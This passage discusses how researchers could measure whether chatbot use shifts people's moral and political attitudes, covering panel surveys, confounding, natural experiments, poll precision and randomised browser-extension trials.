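No published panel survey (one that interviews the same people repeatedly) seems to have tracked both chatbot use and moral or political attitudes for a year or more. The longest follow-up of attitudes appears to be the eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. Sourati and colleagues point out a similar lack of long studies on memory and reasoning.

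A single survey cannot show whether chatbots change people's views, because people who use chatbots differ in other ways from those who don't. Suppose 60% of users and 50% of non-users support legal marijuana. If users are younger, the difference might already have been 9 points before any of them had tried a chatbot. Only repeated interviews with the same people could show that just 1 point of the 10-point difference was new.

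It is also hard to tell who counts as a user. CITP cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for information about elections, depending on the question. Asking people whether a chatbot has changed their views would not help much, since participants in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues underestimated how far the advice had moved them. In surveys, more than half of American adults expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively or at forming relationships, but these answers are predictions about other people and do not measure change in the respondents themselves.

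Even a panel would leave some doubt about what caused a change in people's views. A woman who moves to a city for a new job may start using a chatbot and become more liberal in the same year, both because of the move. Researchers would learn more from a natural experiment, in which something outside people's control gives some of them access to a chatbot and not others. WildChat offers a rough example, because its website had no GPT-4 from July to November. But users could still talk to GPT-3.5 there or go to another site, so this probably changed their exposure to chatbots very little.

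The release of ChatGPT served as a natural experiment for vocabulary because there were thousands of words to compare, and ChatGPT favoured some much more than others. A similar study of opinions could take several hundred questions that pollsters have asked for decades and measure how strongly language models favour one side of each. If chatbots were shifting public opinion, it should have moved most since 2022 on the questions where the models favour one side most strongly, and towards that side. Opinion on some of those questions was already moving that way before 2022, so the study would have to check whether the rate of change differed afterwards.

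The effect might also be too small for polls to detect. If half of adults use chatbots and this raises their support for a policy by 1 percentage point, support in the whole population rises by 0.5 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Averaging over hundreds of questions would help, but only if the models' influence was fairly consistent across them.

A long randomised trial would give the clearest answer. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are in the best position to run one, but suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for a random half of the participants. CITP's audit shows that people will install an extension that asks ChatGPT questions and records the replies, at least for a few days before an election. Getting several thousand people to keep one for a year while secretly changing what their chatbot tells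 them about right and wrong would be much harder to arrange and to justify.
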